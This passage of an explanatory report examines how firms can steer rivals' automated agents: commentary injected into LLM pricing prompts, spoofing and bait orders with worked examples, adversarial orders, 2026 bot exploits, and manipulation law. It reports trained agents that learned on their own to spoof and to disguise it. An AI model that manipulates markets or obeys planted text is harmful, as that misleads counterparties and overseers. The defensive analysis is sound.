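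These theorems describe idealised games. A real firm would need to know how B's profits depend on both prices, and it would have to survive a long period of poor sales while B's software learned to favour the wrong price. Demand would also have to stay fairly stable. If B's software gave more weight to recent sales, it would stop charging $100 sooner. Bichler and colleagues point out that real sellers usually see only the profit from the price they charged, and often know little about demand or their rivals' strategies. It is also unclear which algorithms sellers use. Most experiments on algorithmic collusion study one method, Q-learning, but Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that it is widely used in pricing.

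### Changing how market data looks to a language model

*Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) tests a way for firm A to move B's price without changing any price in the market. A edits part of the market information in the prompt that B's language-model agent receives. A cannot read or change B's own instructions, and its edits contain no instructions. They change the format of rivals' prices ("147 cents" instead of 1.47), change the order of the firms, or add a sentence of commentary, such as a remark that the market is stagnating and demand is weakening.

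Lee and Park simulated markets in which two or three firms sell similar products that each cost $1.00 to supply. In every round, each firm's agent receives its own recent profits and all the firms' prices from the last five rounds, then sets a new price. The prompt gives the agent the exact formula for demand. This formula never changes, so a remark about weakening demand should make no difference to an agent that relies on the formula. Each simulation lasted 300 rounds, and Lee and Park ran nearly every version five times.

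The experiments covered nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but only in markets with two firms. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026.

With two firms, the Nash equilibrium price is about $1.47, and each firm earns 22 cents per potential customer. If the firms maximised their joint profit together, they would charge about $1.92 and earn 34 cents each. Lee and Park report results on an index that is 0 at the equilibrium profit and 1 at the joint maximum. The table converts the index into average profit per firm, in cents per potential customer, over the last 50 rounds. The last two columns show profit when the weak-demand sentence was present but B used one of two defences.

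| Model | No attack | Weak-demand sentence | With text filter | With price limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29 | 1 | 23 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 0 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 18 | 29 | 10 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 21 | −22 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 9 | −23 | 20 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 10 | −21 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2 | −6 | 6 | 1 |

The sentence eliminated nearly all the profit in the GPT-4o markets and caused losses in the markets run by the four small open-weight models. If both firms charged the same price, a loss of 22 cents would mean a price of about $0.57, close to the simulation's minimum of $0.50.

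These figures are averages for the two firms, so they don't show whether A gained anything, but it probably didn't. In the two-firm markets with open-weight models, negative commentary moved the other firm's price by 83% to 99% as much as the target's, although Lee and Park had not altered the other firm's prompt. A therefore cut its own price almost as much as B did, and customers benefited. Lee and Park calculate that a firm that always chose its most profitable response would match only about 42% of a small price cut. A might do better if it set its own prices with a fixed rule instead of another language model, but Lee and Park didn't test that.

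### How reliable the effect is

The effect of the weak-demand sentence is well supported. In a separate control experiment on three models, Lee and Park put neutral sentences in the same position. The weak-demand sentence significantly reduced profit in all three models, but none of the nine comparisons between a neutral sentence and no sentence was statistically significant.

The evidence on formatting and ordering is weaker. In the main experiment, average profit in the Llama-3.1 8B markets rose from 9 cents to 23 cents with the formatting edit and 20 cents with the ordering edit. But the same model earned 31 cents without any attack in the control experiment. This 22-cent gap between the two unattacked results is larger than either increase, so the edits may have had little to do with the increases. Writing prices in words for GPT-4o-mini and reordering the firms for GPT-4o both had effects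 above Lee and Park's threshold for a successful attack, but neither result was statistically significant.

An attacker would also struggle to predict how a given model would respond to a sentence. A remark that the market was stabilising and demand was steady cut GPT-4o-mini's profit to less than 1 cent, but had no significant effect on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5.

Larger models were not consistently safer. The weak-demand sentence cut profit in the Llama-3.1 70B markets from 23 cents to about 1 cent. It had almost no effect on Gemma-2 27B, but that model was earning only about 1 cent before the attack. Several of the open-weight models priced badly even without an attack, so their results are weak evidence of how much a competent pricing agent would lose.

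### Defences against altered market data

The text filter in the table removed the commentary by deleting any line labeled "Market signal:", and it also tidied some number formats. It restored profits to roughly their original level or higher in most of the markets. But Lee and Park had attached that label to every injected sentence, and a real attacker would have no reason to use it. A broader filter could delete all commentary, including useful remarks.

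The price limits required B to charge at least its cost, to change its price by no more than 15% per round, and to stay between $1.00 and $2.50. B could still charge almost exactly its cost, so profits remained low. The Claude Haiku 4.5 markets did worse with the limits than without them. A higher floor would probably protect B better, but it would also prevent B from matching some genuine price cuts. In a further experiment with no attack, the limits raised profit in the markets of one weak model, Qwen-2.5 7B, from 5 cents to 32 cents.

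Lee and Park also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open-weight models. One type separated attacked prompts from clean ones perfectly in all eleven comparisons. But the classifiers were trained on the same attacks, so they may not recognise new ones. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm doesn't have if it rents GPT-4o or Claude from the developer.

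### How a competitor could get access

Lee and Park assume that A can edit B's prompt, and they don't claim that any competitor has done so in a real market. They suggest that A might gain access through an intermediary that formats price data or supplies market commentary. A could own such a company or pay it to favour A. A repricing service with both firms as clients could also do this. A could break into B's data supply as well, but it could then falsify the prices themselves and would have little need to change their format.

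Without an intermediary, A has much less control. It decides how its own website displays its prices, so it could write them in cents or in words, but B's software will often convert them to a standard number before passing them to the language model. On a shared marketplace, the operator normally decides the format and the order of the sellers.

Commentary is the most realistic channel. A can tell the trade press that demand is weakening, and B's agent may read the article if B has connected it to the news. The remark would be one among many in a news feed, whereas in the simulations it appeared directly above the price history. Demand does change, so an agent that lowers its price after reading such a remark isn't necessarily making a mistake. A has deceived nobody if it believes what it told the press, but if it knows that demand is strong, it has put a false report into B's feed.

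## Bait orders that trigger a rival's trading algorithm

Firm A can steer firm B's trading agent without publishing anything, because every order A places becomes part of the market data that B's agent reads. A can profit if it predicts how the agent will react and has a second trade ready to take advantage.

### How software infers value from orders

Market-making software tracks order imbalance to judge where the price is heading. A common version is the number of shares bid for minus the number on offer, divided by their total. It is 0 when the two sides are equal and close to 1 when bids make up almost all of the total, which suggests that the price will rise.

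*Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) models a market in which adding a small buy order at the best bid makes traders more optimistic, and they raise the prices of their own orders even though nothing about the asset has changed.

The inference is reasonable if the people placing orders want to trade. But an order costs little until someone accepts it, so faking demand is much cheaper than buying.

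### Bids that A means to cancel

Suppose B's market-making agent estimates a share's value as

midprice + $0.02 × (bid size − ask size) / (bid size + ask size)

The midprice is halfway between the best bid and the best ask, and sizes are measured in shares. The best bid is $10.00, the best ask is $10.02, and 500 shares are waiting on each side. The imbalance is 0, so the estimate equals the midprice, $10.01. B's agent offers to buy at $10.00, one cent below its estimate.

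A has 1,000 shares to sell. It first adds bids for 4,500 shares at $10.00, which raises the imbalance to 4,500/5,500, or 0.82, and the estimate by about 1.6 cents. B's agent now bids $10.016. A sells it the 1,000 shares for about $16 more than they would have fetched before, then cancels its own bids. The estimate falls back to $10.01, and B has paid $10.016 for each share. (The example ignores rounding to whole cents and the effect of B's own quotes on the midprice.)

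A risks having its bids filled. B's higher bid protects them for a while, because sellers will trade with B first. But if a large seller arrives before A cancels, A may have to buy 4,500 shares for $45,000, and a 0.4-cent fall in the price would then erase its gain.

The formula also limits what A can earn, because the imbalance cannot exceed 1 and so A can never raise the estimate by more than 2 cents. Doubling the false bids to 9,000 shares would raise it by 1.8 cents instead of 1.6. In a busier market with 50,000 shares on each side, the original 4,500 would earn A only 86 cents. A spoofer therefore does best in thinly traded markets and has to repeat the trick many times. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity*, found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable and did less harm to other traders when the market was liquid.

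### Small purchases that A means to make

Now suppose B's agent instead raises both its quotes by 10 cents whenever someone buys from it, whatever the size of the purchase. The rule is meant to protect B from buyers who know something that B doesn't.

B's agent starts by offering to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02. A buys one share five times, at $10.02, $10.12, $10.22, $10.32 and $10.42, for a total of $51.10. B's agent now offers to buy at $10.50. A sells it 1,000 shares at that price and receives $500 more than it would have at the start. A can also sell the five bait shares back for $52.50, a profit of $1.40.

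The agent is vulnerable because it reacts to one share as strongly as to a thousand. If it raised its quotes by 10 cents for every 1,000 shares bought, A's five one-share purchases would raise them by a twentieth of a cent and earn A about 50 cents. Two Norwegian day traders exploited a real market maker's software in much the same way, and their case reached Norway's Supreme Court.

A less crude rule can have a similar weakness. If a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size, four purchases of 100 shares move it twice as far as one purchase of 400. A trader can then push the price up with small purchases and sell in one block. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes one trained agent in a simulated market of retail traders who copied each other. The agent learned to manipulate the market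 in repeated cycles, though nobody had programmed it to.

Only the first worked example is spoofing, because A intends to cancel its 4,500-share bid. In the second, A pays for every share it orders, and B's own rule sets every price.

### Simulated markets with a spoofer

Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market with 28 or 65 ordinary traders and one spoofer. Some of the ordinary traders ignored the order book and relied on their own imprecise estimates of the asset's value. Others also learned from the book. A learning trader who wanted to buy estimated the chance that a bid at price P would succeed:

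f(P) = S / (S + R)

S counts recent bids at or below P that led to a trade and recent offers to sell at or below P. Both suggest that a bid at P would succeed. R counts recent bids at or above P that failed. The trader then chose the price with the highest expected profit, weighing a better price against a lower chance of trading.

Unfilled spoof bids add to R, so lower bids look less likely to succeed and learning buyers offer more. Learning sellers use a mirror image of the formula, in which a bid at or above P counts as a sign that somebody would pay P, so the spoof bids also lead them to ask for more.

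The spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the best bid. Without spoofing, the book held an average of 12 units per side in markets with 28 traders and 30 units per side in markets with 65. Whenever the best bid moved, the spoofer cancelled its order and placed a new one. Wang and colleagues assumed that it could do this instantly, so its order never traded. A real spoofer would face more risk of its order trading.

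Prices rose in every market that contained learning traders. With 28 traders, the learning traders together lost an average of 184 in the simulation's currency, about 1% of all possible gains from trade, while those who ignored the order book gained 19. With 65 traders, the learning traders lost 238 and those who ignored the book gained 40.

The false bids added little to the spoofer's own profit. With 28 traders, buying one unit cheaply and selling it later earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it. With 65 traders, spoofing raised the profit from 46.3 to 50.5. These figures are for a single unit, so a spoofer with more to sell could gain more.

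Wang and colleagues let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, and in most markets some of them still learned from the order book. These traders gained more from the information than they lost to the spoofer, so a spoofer can expect to keep finding victims.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, found the same pattern of winners and losers in a larger simulation with 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from order imbalance. The spoofer harmed the fast traders, though the one with the quickest connection to the exchange was harmed least. The ordinary traders gained, presumably because the fast ones could no longer exploit them. Larger false orders did more harm up to a limit, which is consistent with the formula in the first worked example.

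Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a learning agent rewarded only for profit, and the agent learned to spoof on its own. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) argues that any learning algorithm can come to manipulate the order book unintentionally, and that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour this. A's agent could therefore start baiting B's even if nobody at A planned it.

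### Making an agent harder to bait

Wang and colleagues tested an exchange that hides the prices nearest the middle of the order book. In the market with the smallest price shocks, hiding only the best bid and ask made spoofing unprofitable. In two more volatile markets, this sometimes worked, but some stable outcomes still included spoofing. Hiding prices also deprives honest traders of information, but they conclude that the benefits outweigh this loss in markets with moderate shocks.

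B can protect itself without the exchange's help by having its agent ignore orders at the price level where spoof orders tend to appear. The learning traders did almost as well when they ignored the second or third level of the book, but worse when they ignored the best bid and ask. A spoofer that learns which level the agent ignores can move its orders to another. Adding a random adjustment to the agent's prices also helped, both with and without a spoofer in the market.

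Developers can also train a market maker against an adversary. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) uses one that chooses unfavourable market conditions, such as a steady price drift. This training may make the agent more cautious, but the adversary does not place bait orders, so the study doesn't show how well the agent would resist them.

Spoofers are hard to catch because honest traders also cancel orders constantly. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders (orders to buy or sell only at a stated price or better) on Nasdaq, with a median order lifetime of under a second. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model learned to spoof and to disguise its orders as ordinary market making.

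### Calculated orders against prediction models

The spoofers in these simulations imitated a human tactic or found it by trial and error. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead calculated which extra orders would mislead a model. They trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network to predict whether the price of Ford, General Electric or Nvidia shares would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. Each model received one minute of Nasdaq order-book data from autumn 2019, condensed into an average price weighted by the number of shares at each price. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

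The table shows how often one of the neural networks was right. The random orders were worth over $2 million, and the last column gives the average capital needed for the calculated orders.

| Stock | No attack | Random orders | Calculated orders | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

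The calculated orders for Ford and General Electric amounted to about 0.4% of the shares in the book. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares traded less and cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, so the attacker could not adjust the average as finely.

Goldblum and colleagues call this first attack unrealistic because the attacker has to know how the model works, what the correct prediction is, and what other traders will do during the minute. They therefore tried a fixed sequence of orders, calculated in advance on their own model. On new Ford data, a sequence built on one kind of neural network fooled the other kind 40% of the time, with orders amounting to 0.8% of the order book. Some of the sequences resembled human spoofing, although nobody had programmed them to.

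The 40% figure covers only predictions that were correct before the attack, and the models were usually wrong even without one. Goldblum and colleagues added their orders to historical data, so other traders could not react to the orders. They measured wrong predictions, not bad trades or lost money, and their models were deliberately simple, not meant to match those of professional firms. The study is good evidence that small, well-chosen orders can mislead a model that random orders barely affect, but it does not show that anyone could profit from this in a live market.

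In *Adversarial trading* (2021), Miot placed bait orders in a simulated order book and found that they harmed some of the participants. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) used real orders from a cryptocurrency exchange to estimate how much a spoofer could have gained from each one. It found that 31% of the large orders placed between 4 and 7 December 2024 could have spoofed the market, but it did not measure how many traders meant to cancel their orders. An order's distance from the best price mattered a great deal. Byrd had found no effect of distance, but he tested only a narrow range.

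Trading agents built on language models may create another way to distort the order book. Wang and Saxena point out that if many such agents used limit orders, one false report could lead them all to place or cancel orders on the same side. Other firms' software would then react to demand that existed only because of the report. A could plant such a report to bait B's market maker without placing the misleading orders itself. Wang and Saxena did not test this because their agent didn't place limit orders.

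### Traps for bots in 2026

On 17 January 2026 a trader exploited market-making bots on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens. The contract asked whether the cryptocurrency XRP would rise between 12:45 and 1:00 p.m. New York time. According to an account published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, the trader bought "up" shares at almost any price and pushed their price to 70 cents, even though XRP had fallen by 0.3%. The bots were programmed to sell more as the price rose, so the trader collected about 77,000 shares at an average of 48 cents.

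Two minutes before the deadline, a wallet reportedly linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP on the exchange Binance. In thin weekend trading, the purchase raised the price by 0.5%, enough for the "up" shares to pay out. Selling those shares at 70 cents while XRP was falling would have been a good trade for the bots if nobody could have changed the result.

MEXC puts the cost at $6,200 and the profit at about $233,000. But buying 77,000 shares at 48 cents and redeeming them at $1 would make a profit of only about $40,000, so the larger figure must include other trades or be wrong. The case combines a bait with a manipulated reference price. The XRP purchase decided who won the bet but did not trigger the bots, which had already sold. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* reports a debate over whether the strategy was market manipulation.

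In a working paper, David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu found signs of similar last-minute trading in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. Castro (2026), in *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds*, reports that they examined 16,000 contracts and estimated that a small group of traders may have gained $8.2 million. Bursts of one-sided trading on Binance moved Bitcoin's price just before contracts settled, and the price then reversed sharply. The losers were largely retail traders, so the paper is better evidence that traders move reference prices than that they do so to exploit bots.

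The largest reported trap of 2026 caught jaredfromsubway.eth, a trading bot on the Ethereum blockchain. It is a "sandwich" bot, which trades before and after another person's transaction and profits from the price change at that person's expense. The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend* links its address to roughly 70% of such attacks on Ethereum.

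The Block's *Notorious 'jaredfromsubway' MEV bot drained for roughly $7.5 million in counter-MEV honeypot* (2026) reports that, over several weeks, the attacker created 66 counterfeit tokens that imitated well-known ones, along with fake markets for them. The bot treated these as profitable opportunities. To pursue them, it gave the attacker's programs approvals, which are permissions to withdraw real tokens from the bot's account up to a set limit.

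In small trades, the attacker's programs used up each approval as expected, and the bot made small but real profits. In larger trades, the programs left the approvals open. On 20 June the attacker used the open approvals to withdraw about $7.5 million in a single transaction. No security firm has traced a loss much above that amount, although an account on X using the bot's name, probably run by an impersonator, claimed a loss of $15 million.

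The small profits worked like a bait order because the bot predictably pursued a certain kind of trade. But the attacker withdrew the bot's money directly, whereas B in the worked examples loses money by trading at a bad price. The counterfeit tokens also make the scheme partly a false feed. In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno exploited a different weakness in bots of this kind, making about $25 million from a bait-and-switch, according to Protos. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker in the 2026 case, so it is unclear whether a competing trader set the trap.

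## Market manipulation

Laws against market manipulation protect prices in financial markets, so they apply mainly when Firm A steers Firm B's trading agent rather than its pricing agent. Even then, courts have reached opposite results on similar conduct. Two day traders in Norway who baited a market maker's software were acquitted, but an American who baited other firms' software with orders he meant to cancel was sentenced to three years in prison.

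### What the rules require

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules for securities, such as shares and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces a separate set for commodities and the contracts based on them. Those contracts include futures, in which two parties fix the price of a later sale, and swaps, in which they exchange payments that depend on a price or rate.

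Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits making a series of transactions in a security that creates active trading or moves the price, if the purpose is to induce other people to buy or sell. The section covers "actual or apparent" active trading, so the trades can be genuine, and its wording doesn't require anyone to be deceived.

Section 10(b) of the same act is broader. It prohibits any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" that breaks an SEC rule and is connected with the purchase or sale of a security. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits schemes to defraud, false or misleading statements of material fact, and practices that work as a fraud on any person. The CFTC's *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011) cites Supreme Court decisions holding that liability requires intentional misconduct,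 not just negligence.

That document introduced Rule 180.1, which applies similar language to swaps, futures and sales of commodities. It goes further than the securities rule by explicitly covering attempts and reckless conduct, and a violation doesn't require any effect on the market price. Congress separately banned spoofing on regulated futures exchanges in 2010. To prove spoofing, a prosecutor must show that the trader intended to cancel an order when placing it, but not that the price moved.

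The European Union puts most of this in one provision, Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation. Its main categories are:

- trades, orders or other behaviour likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price
- behaviour likely to secure a price at an abnormal or artificial level
- a fictitious device or other deception that is likely to affect the price
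- false or misleading information, if the person spreading it knew or ought to have known that it was false.

Someone accused under either of the first two categories has a defence if the conduct had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice the regulator had accepted. Britain kept Article 12, with amendments, after leaving the EU.

| Rule | State of mind | Effect required |
|---|---|---|
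| Section 9(a)(2), securities | Purpose of inducing others to trade | Active trading or a change in price |
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5, securities | Intent | A link to a purchase or sale |
| Spoofing ban, futures exchanges | Intent to cancel when placing the order | None |
| Rule 180.1, commodities, futures and swaps | Intent or recklessness | A link to a covered contract |
| Article 12, financial instruments | Usually none stated; for false information, negligence is enough | A likely false signal or effect on price |

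### Misleading the market or one firm's software

A firm can mislead a rival's agent without distorting the market. Suppose firm A plants a false report in a data service that only firm B uses, and the report leads B's agent to sell 500 Apple shares at the normal price. An order of that size would have almost no effect on Apple's price. If the shares then rise by $2, B misses a gain of $1,000.

Section 9(a)(2) doesn't cover this, because A made no series of trades. Section 10(b) fits better, because it prohibits deceptive devices as well as manipulative ones, and Rule 10b-5 protects "any person". If the product were a future, Rule 180.1 could apply for the same reason. The result under Article 12 is less certain, because the deception category requires a likely effect on the price, and it is debatable whether a report sent to a single reader gives a false signal about a share.

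American judges describe manipulation in terms of the market. The Second Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court that covers New York, quoted an earlier decision describing the core of manipulation as deceiving investors into believing that natural supply and demand set the price. A's conduct does not meet that test, because A deceived B but did not interfere with the market.

The difference also affects who can sue. Section 9 lets anyone who bought or sold at a price affected by manipulation sue a person who wilfully took part in it. Under Rule 10b-5, a private plaintiff must show that it relied on the deception, though a regulator need not. B would have to show that its software relied on the false report, which raises the question of whether software can be deceived.

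Misleading B's market-making agent can also distort the market. If A tricks the agent into raising its quotes, A changes a public price, and in a thinly traded share, B's quotes may be the best prices available.

### Can a real trade manipulate the market?

If A is willing to complete every trade, a prosecutor has to base the case on A's reason for trading. American regulators have argued that a bad reason can be enough. As the law firm Willkie (2019) describes their theory, a bid or offer implies something about the trader's reason for making it, so a trader who hides a purpose other than profit deceives the market. Willkie objects that Congress prohibited only manipulative or deceptive conduct, and that bad intent alone doesn't make a trade manipulative or deceptive if it is made openly.

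Under the CFTC's explanation of Rule 180.1, traders may keep lawfully obtained market information to themselves, and silence is deceptive only when there is a duty to speak. A defendant who hid a motive therefore has some support for arguing that this was merely silence.

Courts have struggled with whether manipulative intent alone can make open-market trades unlawful. In SEC v. Masri, the SEC accused a trader of buying shares just before the market closed to push up the closing price. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the court rejected the argument that Congress had clearly meant to ban such trading, because trading is normally heaviest just before the close. It then considered whether intent alone was enough.

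In *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), the Second Circuit held that intent can sometimes turn otherwise legitimate trading into manipulation. Investors claimed that Credit Suisse had made hedging trades (trades that offset its own risk) to trigger a shortage of liquidity and destroy the value of notes it had sold. Katten's *Second Circuit Opinion Allows Market Manipulation Claims Based on Hedging Activity* explains that the manipulation claim depended entirely on the bank's alleged purpose. The court let the claim proceed but did not decide whether the allegations were true. In 2022, the same court repeated that intent is sometimes the only difference between legitimate trading and manipulation.

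A purpose test can catch trades that make sense only because of their effect on other people's orders. But under such a test, two traders can place identical orders and only one of them breaks the law. Investigators usually have to infer the purpose from the trading pattern, which may have an innocent explanation. For securities, the regulators have the better textual argument, because section 9(a)(2) expressly covers actual trading done to induce others to trade. Their argument is weaker under section 10(b) and Rule 180.1, which require manipulation or deception.

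### The Timber Hill case

European law mostly avoids the problem of motive by looking at a trade's effect, but this test can cover conduct that no one wants to punish. Norway's Supreme Court faced this difficulty in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). Norway is not in the EU, but it had adopted the EU's 2003 market abuse directive, the predecessor of the Market Abuse Regulation.

The two defendants were day traders who used internet brokers and sold all their shares by the end of each day. They didn't know each other, and each had discovered, by watching orders and trades, a weakness in the software of Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. Timber Hill acted as a market maker in three thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange: Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. After each trade, its software moved both its buy and sell quotes, however few shares had changed hands.

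A trader would first buy a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's normal selling price. The software then raised both its buying and selling prices. The trader bought a few more shares at the new selling price, and the software withdrew the rest of its offer and raised both prices again. After several small purchases, Timber Hill's buying price was well above what the trader had paid for the first block. The trader then sold everything back to Timber Hill, often in several trades, as the software lowered its prices.

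The traders also used the method in reverse. They sold shares first, pushed the price down with small sales, then bought the shares back at the lower price. They had to finish each round before somebody else's order disturbed the pattern, usually within minutes.

The charges covered 42 rounds by one trader and 30 by the other between November 2007 and March 2008. The traders' gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner, or about 5,500 kroner per round on average, though some rounds lost money. The exchange's surveillance system repeatedly raised alarms. On 14 March 2008, trading in Odfjell B became so volatile that the head of surveillance halted it.

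Oslo District Court convicted both traders in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court, which upheld the acquittals on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two.

### Why the traders won

All five judges agreed that the traders' conduct fell within the wording of the ban. Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, acknowledged that much ordinary share trading aims to profit from short-term price swings. These traders, however, had created the swings themselves by buying shares they had no real interest in owning. Their purchases gave a misleading signal about demand, even though the purchases were real and could lose money.

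Two expert witnesses argued that a rational observer would recognise the tactic. The traders repeatedly passed up shares at one price and then bought at a higher one, which makes no sense for someone who wants the shares. Webster replied that only a trained observer would notice this, partly because other market participants could not see that one person was behind all the trades.

The judges also found that the price was artificial, because it resulted from the traders' use of the software's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand. It didn't matter that the effect was brief. Webster cited a 2011 decision in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time. The trader in that case had pushed a share down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares during that second. The share soon settled at €80.15.

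The separate ban on trades connected with deceptive behaviour did not apply. Webster read it as requiring deception in addition to the trades themselves, such as an accompanying false rumour.

The majority acquitted under an unwritten principle of Norwegian criminal law that lets a court excuse conduct when a statute's wording covers more than the legislature meant to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who wants many shares but places small orders to avoid raising the price. Those orders mislead the market about demand, but nobody regards this as a crime.

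She saw good reasons to convict the traders, who had clearly intended to manipulate the price and had no respectable aim that could justify it. But the experts and other market participants said that the market generally accepted such tactics. The traders had given no false information and were small players who could do little harm. The experts thought that others would not have concluded that the price was too low, since the traders usually took only part of the shares on offer.

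In the traders' favour, Webster reasoned that exploiting the flaw in the machine's design had helped remove a market inefficiency, because Timber Hill stopped adjusting its price irrationally after each trade. She also reasoned that a firm may sensibly choose software that rivals can exploit if a better program would cost more than the resulting losses. She had misgivings about using criminal law to limit how other investors adapt to such software. She reached her conclusion "under tvil" (with doubt).

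Judge Tønder, in dissent, said the artificial prices mattered more than the flaw that made them possible. A human trader would soon notice the losses and stop, but the software kept repeating the mistake until the people responsible for it noticed. Every round put a false price into the market. The head of a bank's derivatives department had complained to the exchange several times, and swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

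Tønder also thought that traders who discover such a flaw should report it to the regulator and ask whether they may use it. Under the statute, profit alone was not a legitimate reason to create an artificial price, and the regulator had not accepted the practice. A broad national exception would also undermine the common European rules.

The majority's reliance on openness is hard to reconcile with its finding that others could not see who was behind the trades. Its argument that Timber Hill was responsible for its own software is stronger, at least as a reason not to impose a criminal penalty. A similar argument arose in the US case of the cryptocurrency trader Avraham Eisenberg. Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025) notes that a platform's code can define what its users may expect, but that the court did not apply this reasoning to Eisenberg's effect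 on prices outside the platform.

### Would later EU rules change the result?

The Market Abuse Regulation replaced the 2003 directive but kept its bans on misleading signals and artificial prices almost unchanged. All five Norwegian judges had already found that the traders' conduct fell within that wording. The outcome of a new trial would therefore depend on whether a court could still apply the unwritten exception.

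Article 12 now leaves less room for it. Manipulation under the article includes placing orders that create a misleading signal "to initiate or exacerbate a trend". The traders' small purchases fit that description well, because each one started or extended a rise in Timber Hill's quotes. The article covers orders placed by any means, so their use of home computers would not matter.

The regulation also aims for uniform rules across Europe, which supports Tønder's objection to a wide national exception. A conviction therefore seems more likely today than in 2012, though not certain. The majority was particularly worried about criminal punishment, so a court might be more willing to uphold an administrative fine.

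### The Coscia case

Michael Coscia traded futures for about ten weeks in 2011 using two programs written to his specifications. Their designer testified that Coscia wanted orders that would act "like a decoy", which the designer understood to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes how the programs worked.

In one round, Coscia offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and the small sell order traded. To buy the contracts back, the program bid for five at a slightly lower price and placed sell orders for 184 contracts to make supply look plentiful. That small order also traded, and the program cancelled the large sell orders. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating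 it tens of thousands of times.

A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud, and he received 36 months in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017), he was the first trader convicted under the spoofing ban.

Coscia argued that his large orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and that cancellation alone proves little because high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The court answered that the test is the trader's intention when placing the order. An honest trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

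The programs were strong evidence of this. They cancelled the large orders after a short time, or as soon as one began to trade, or when the small order had traded in full. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones did. About 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

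Other firms described their losses. Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, a trader from Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets probably lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court noted testimony that the large orders had tricked algorithms. It did not say that this weakened the fraud case or suggest that the victims should have programmed their software better.

Coscia and the Norwegian traders both profited from software that responded predictably to orders. The main difference is that the Norwegians completed their trades, while Coscia relied on large orders he intended to cancel. Scale may have mattered too, since the majority of the Norwegian court stressed how little harm the two defendants could do. Coscia's trading would fit Article 12's description of orders that give a misleading signal.

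In an earlier case, United States v. Radley, a Texas court held that high bids for propane were not misleading because the traders were willing and able to honour them. The Seventh Circuit did not reject that reasoning, but said Coscia's case was different because he had built a program to create an illusion of market movement while avoiding trades on his large orders.

### Planted text

Planted text is the hardest of the four cases to fit into these rules, because an instruction to B's agent is neither a trade nor an order in the market. Suppose A owns 50,000 shares in a small company and hides text on its website telling B's agent to buy them. B's purchases raise the price from $2.00 to $2.20, and A sells its shares for $10,000 more than they were worth before.

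Article 12 could cover this, since it applies to "any other behaviour" likely to produce an artificial price, as well as to deceptive devices that affect prices. Section 9(a)(2) fits poorly because A's own sales came after the price rise and did not cause it, and publishing text is not a transaction. Section 10(b) fits better if a court accepts that a hidden instruction is a manipulative or deceptive device.

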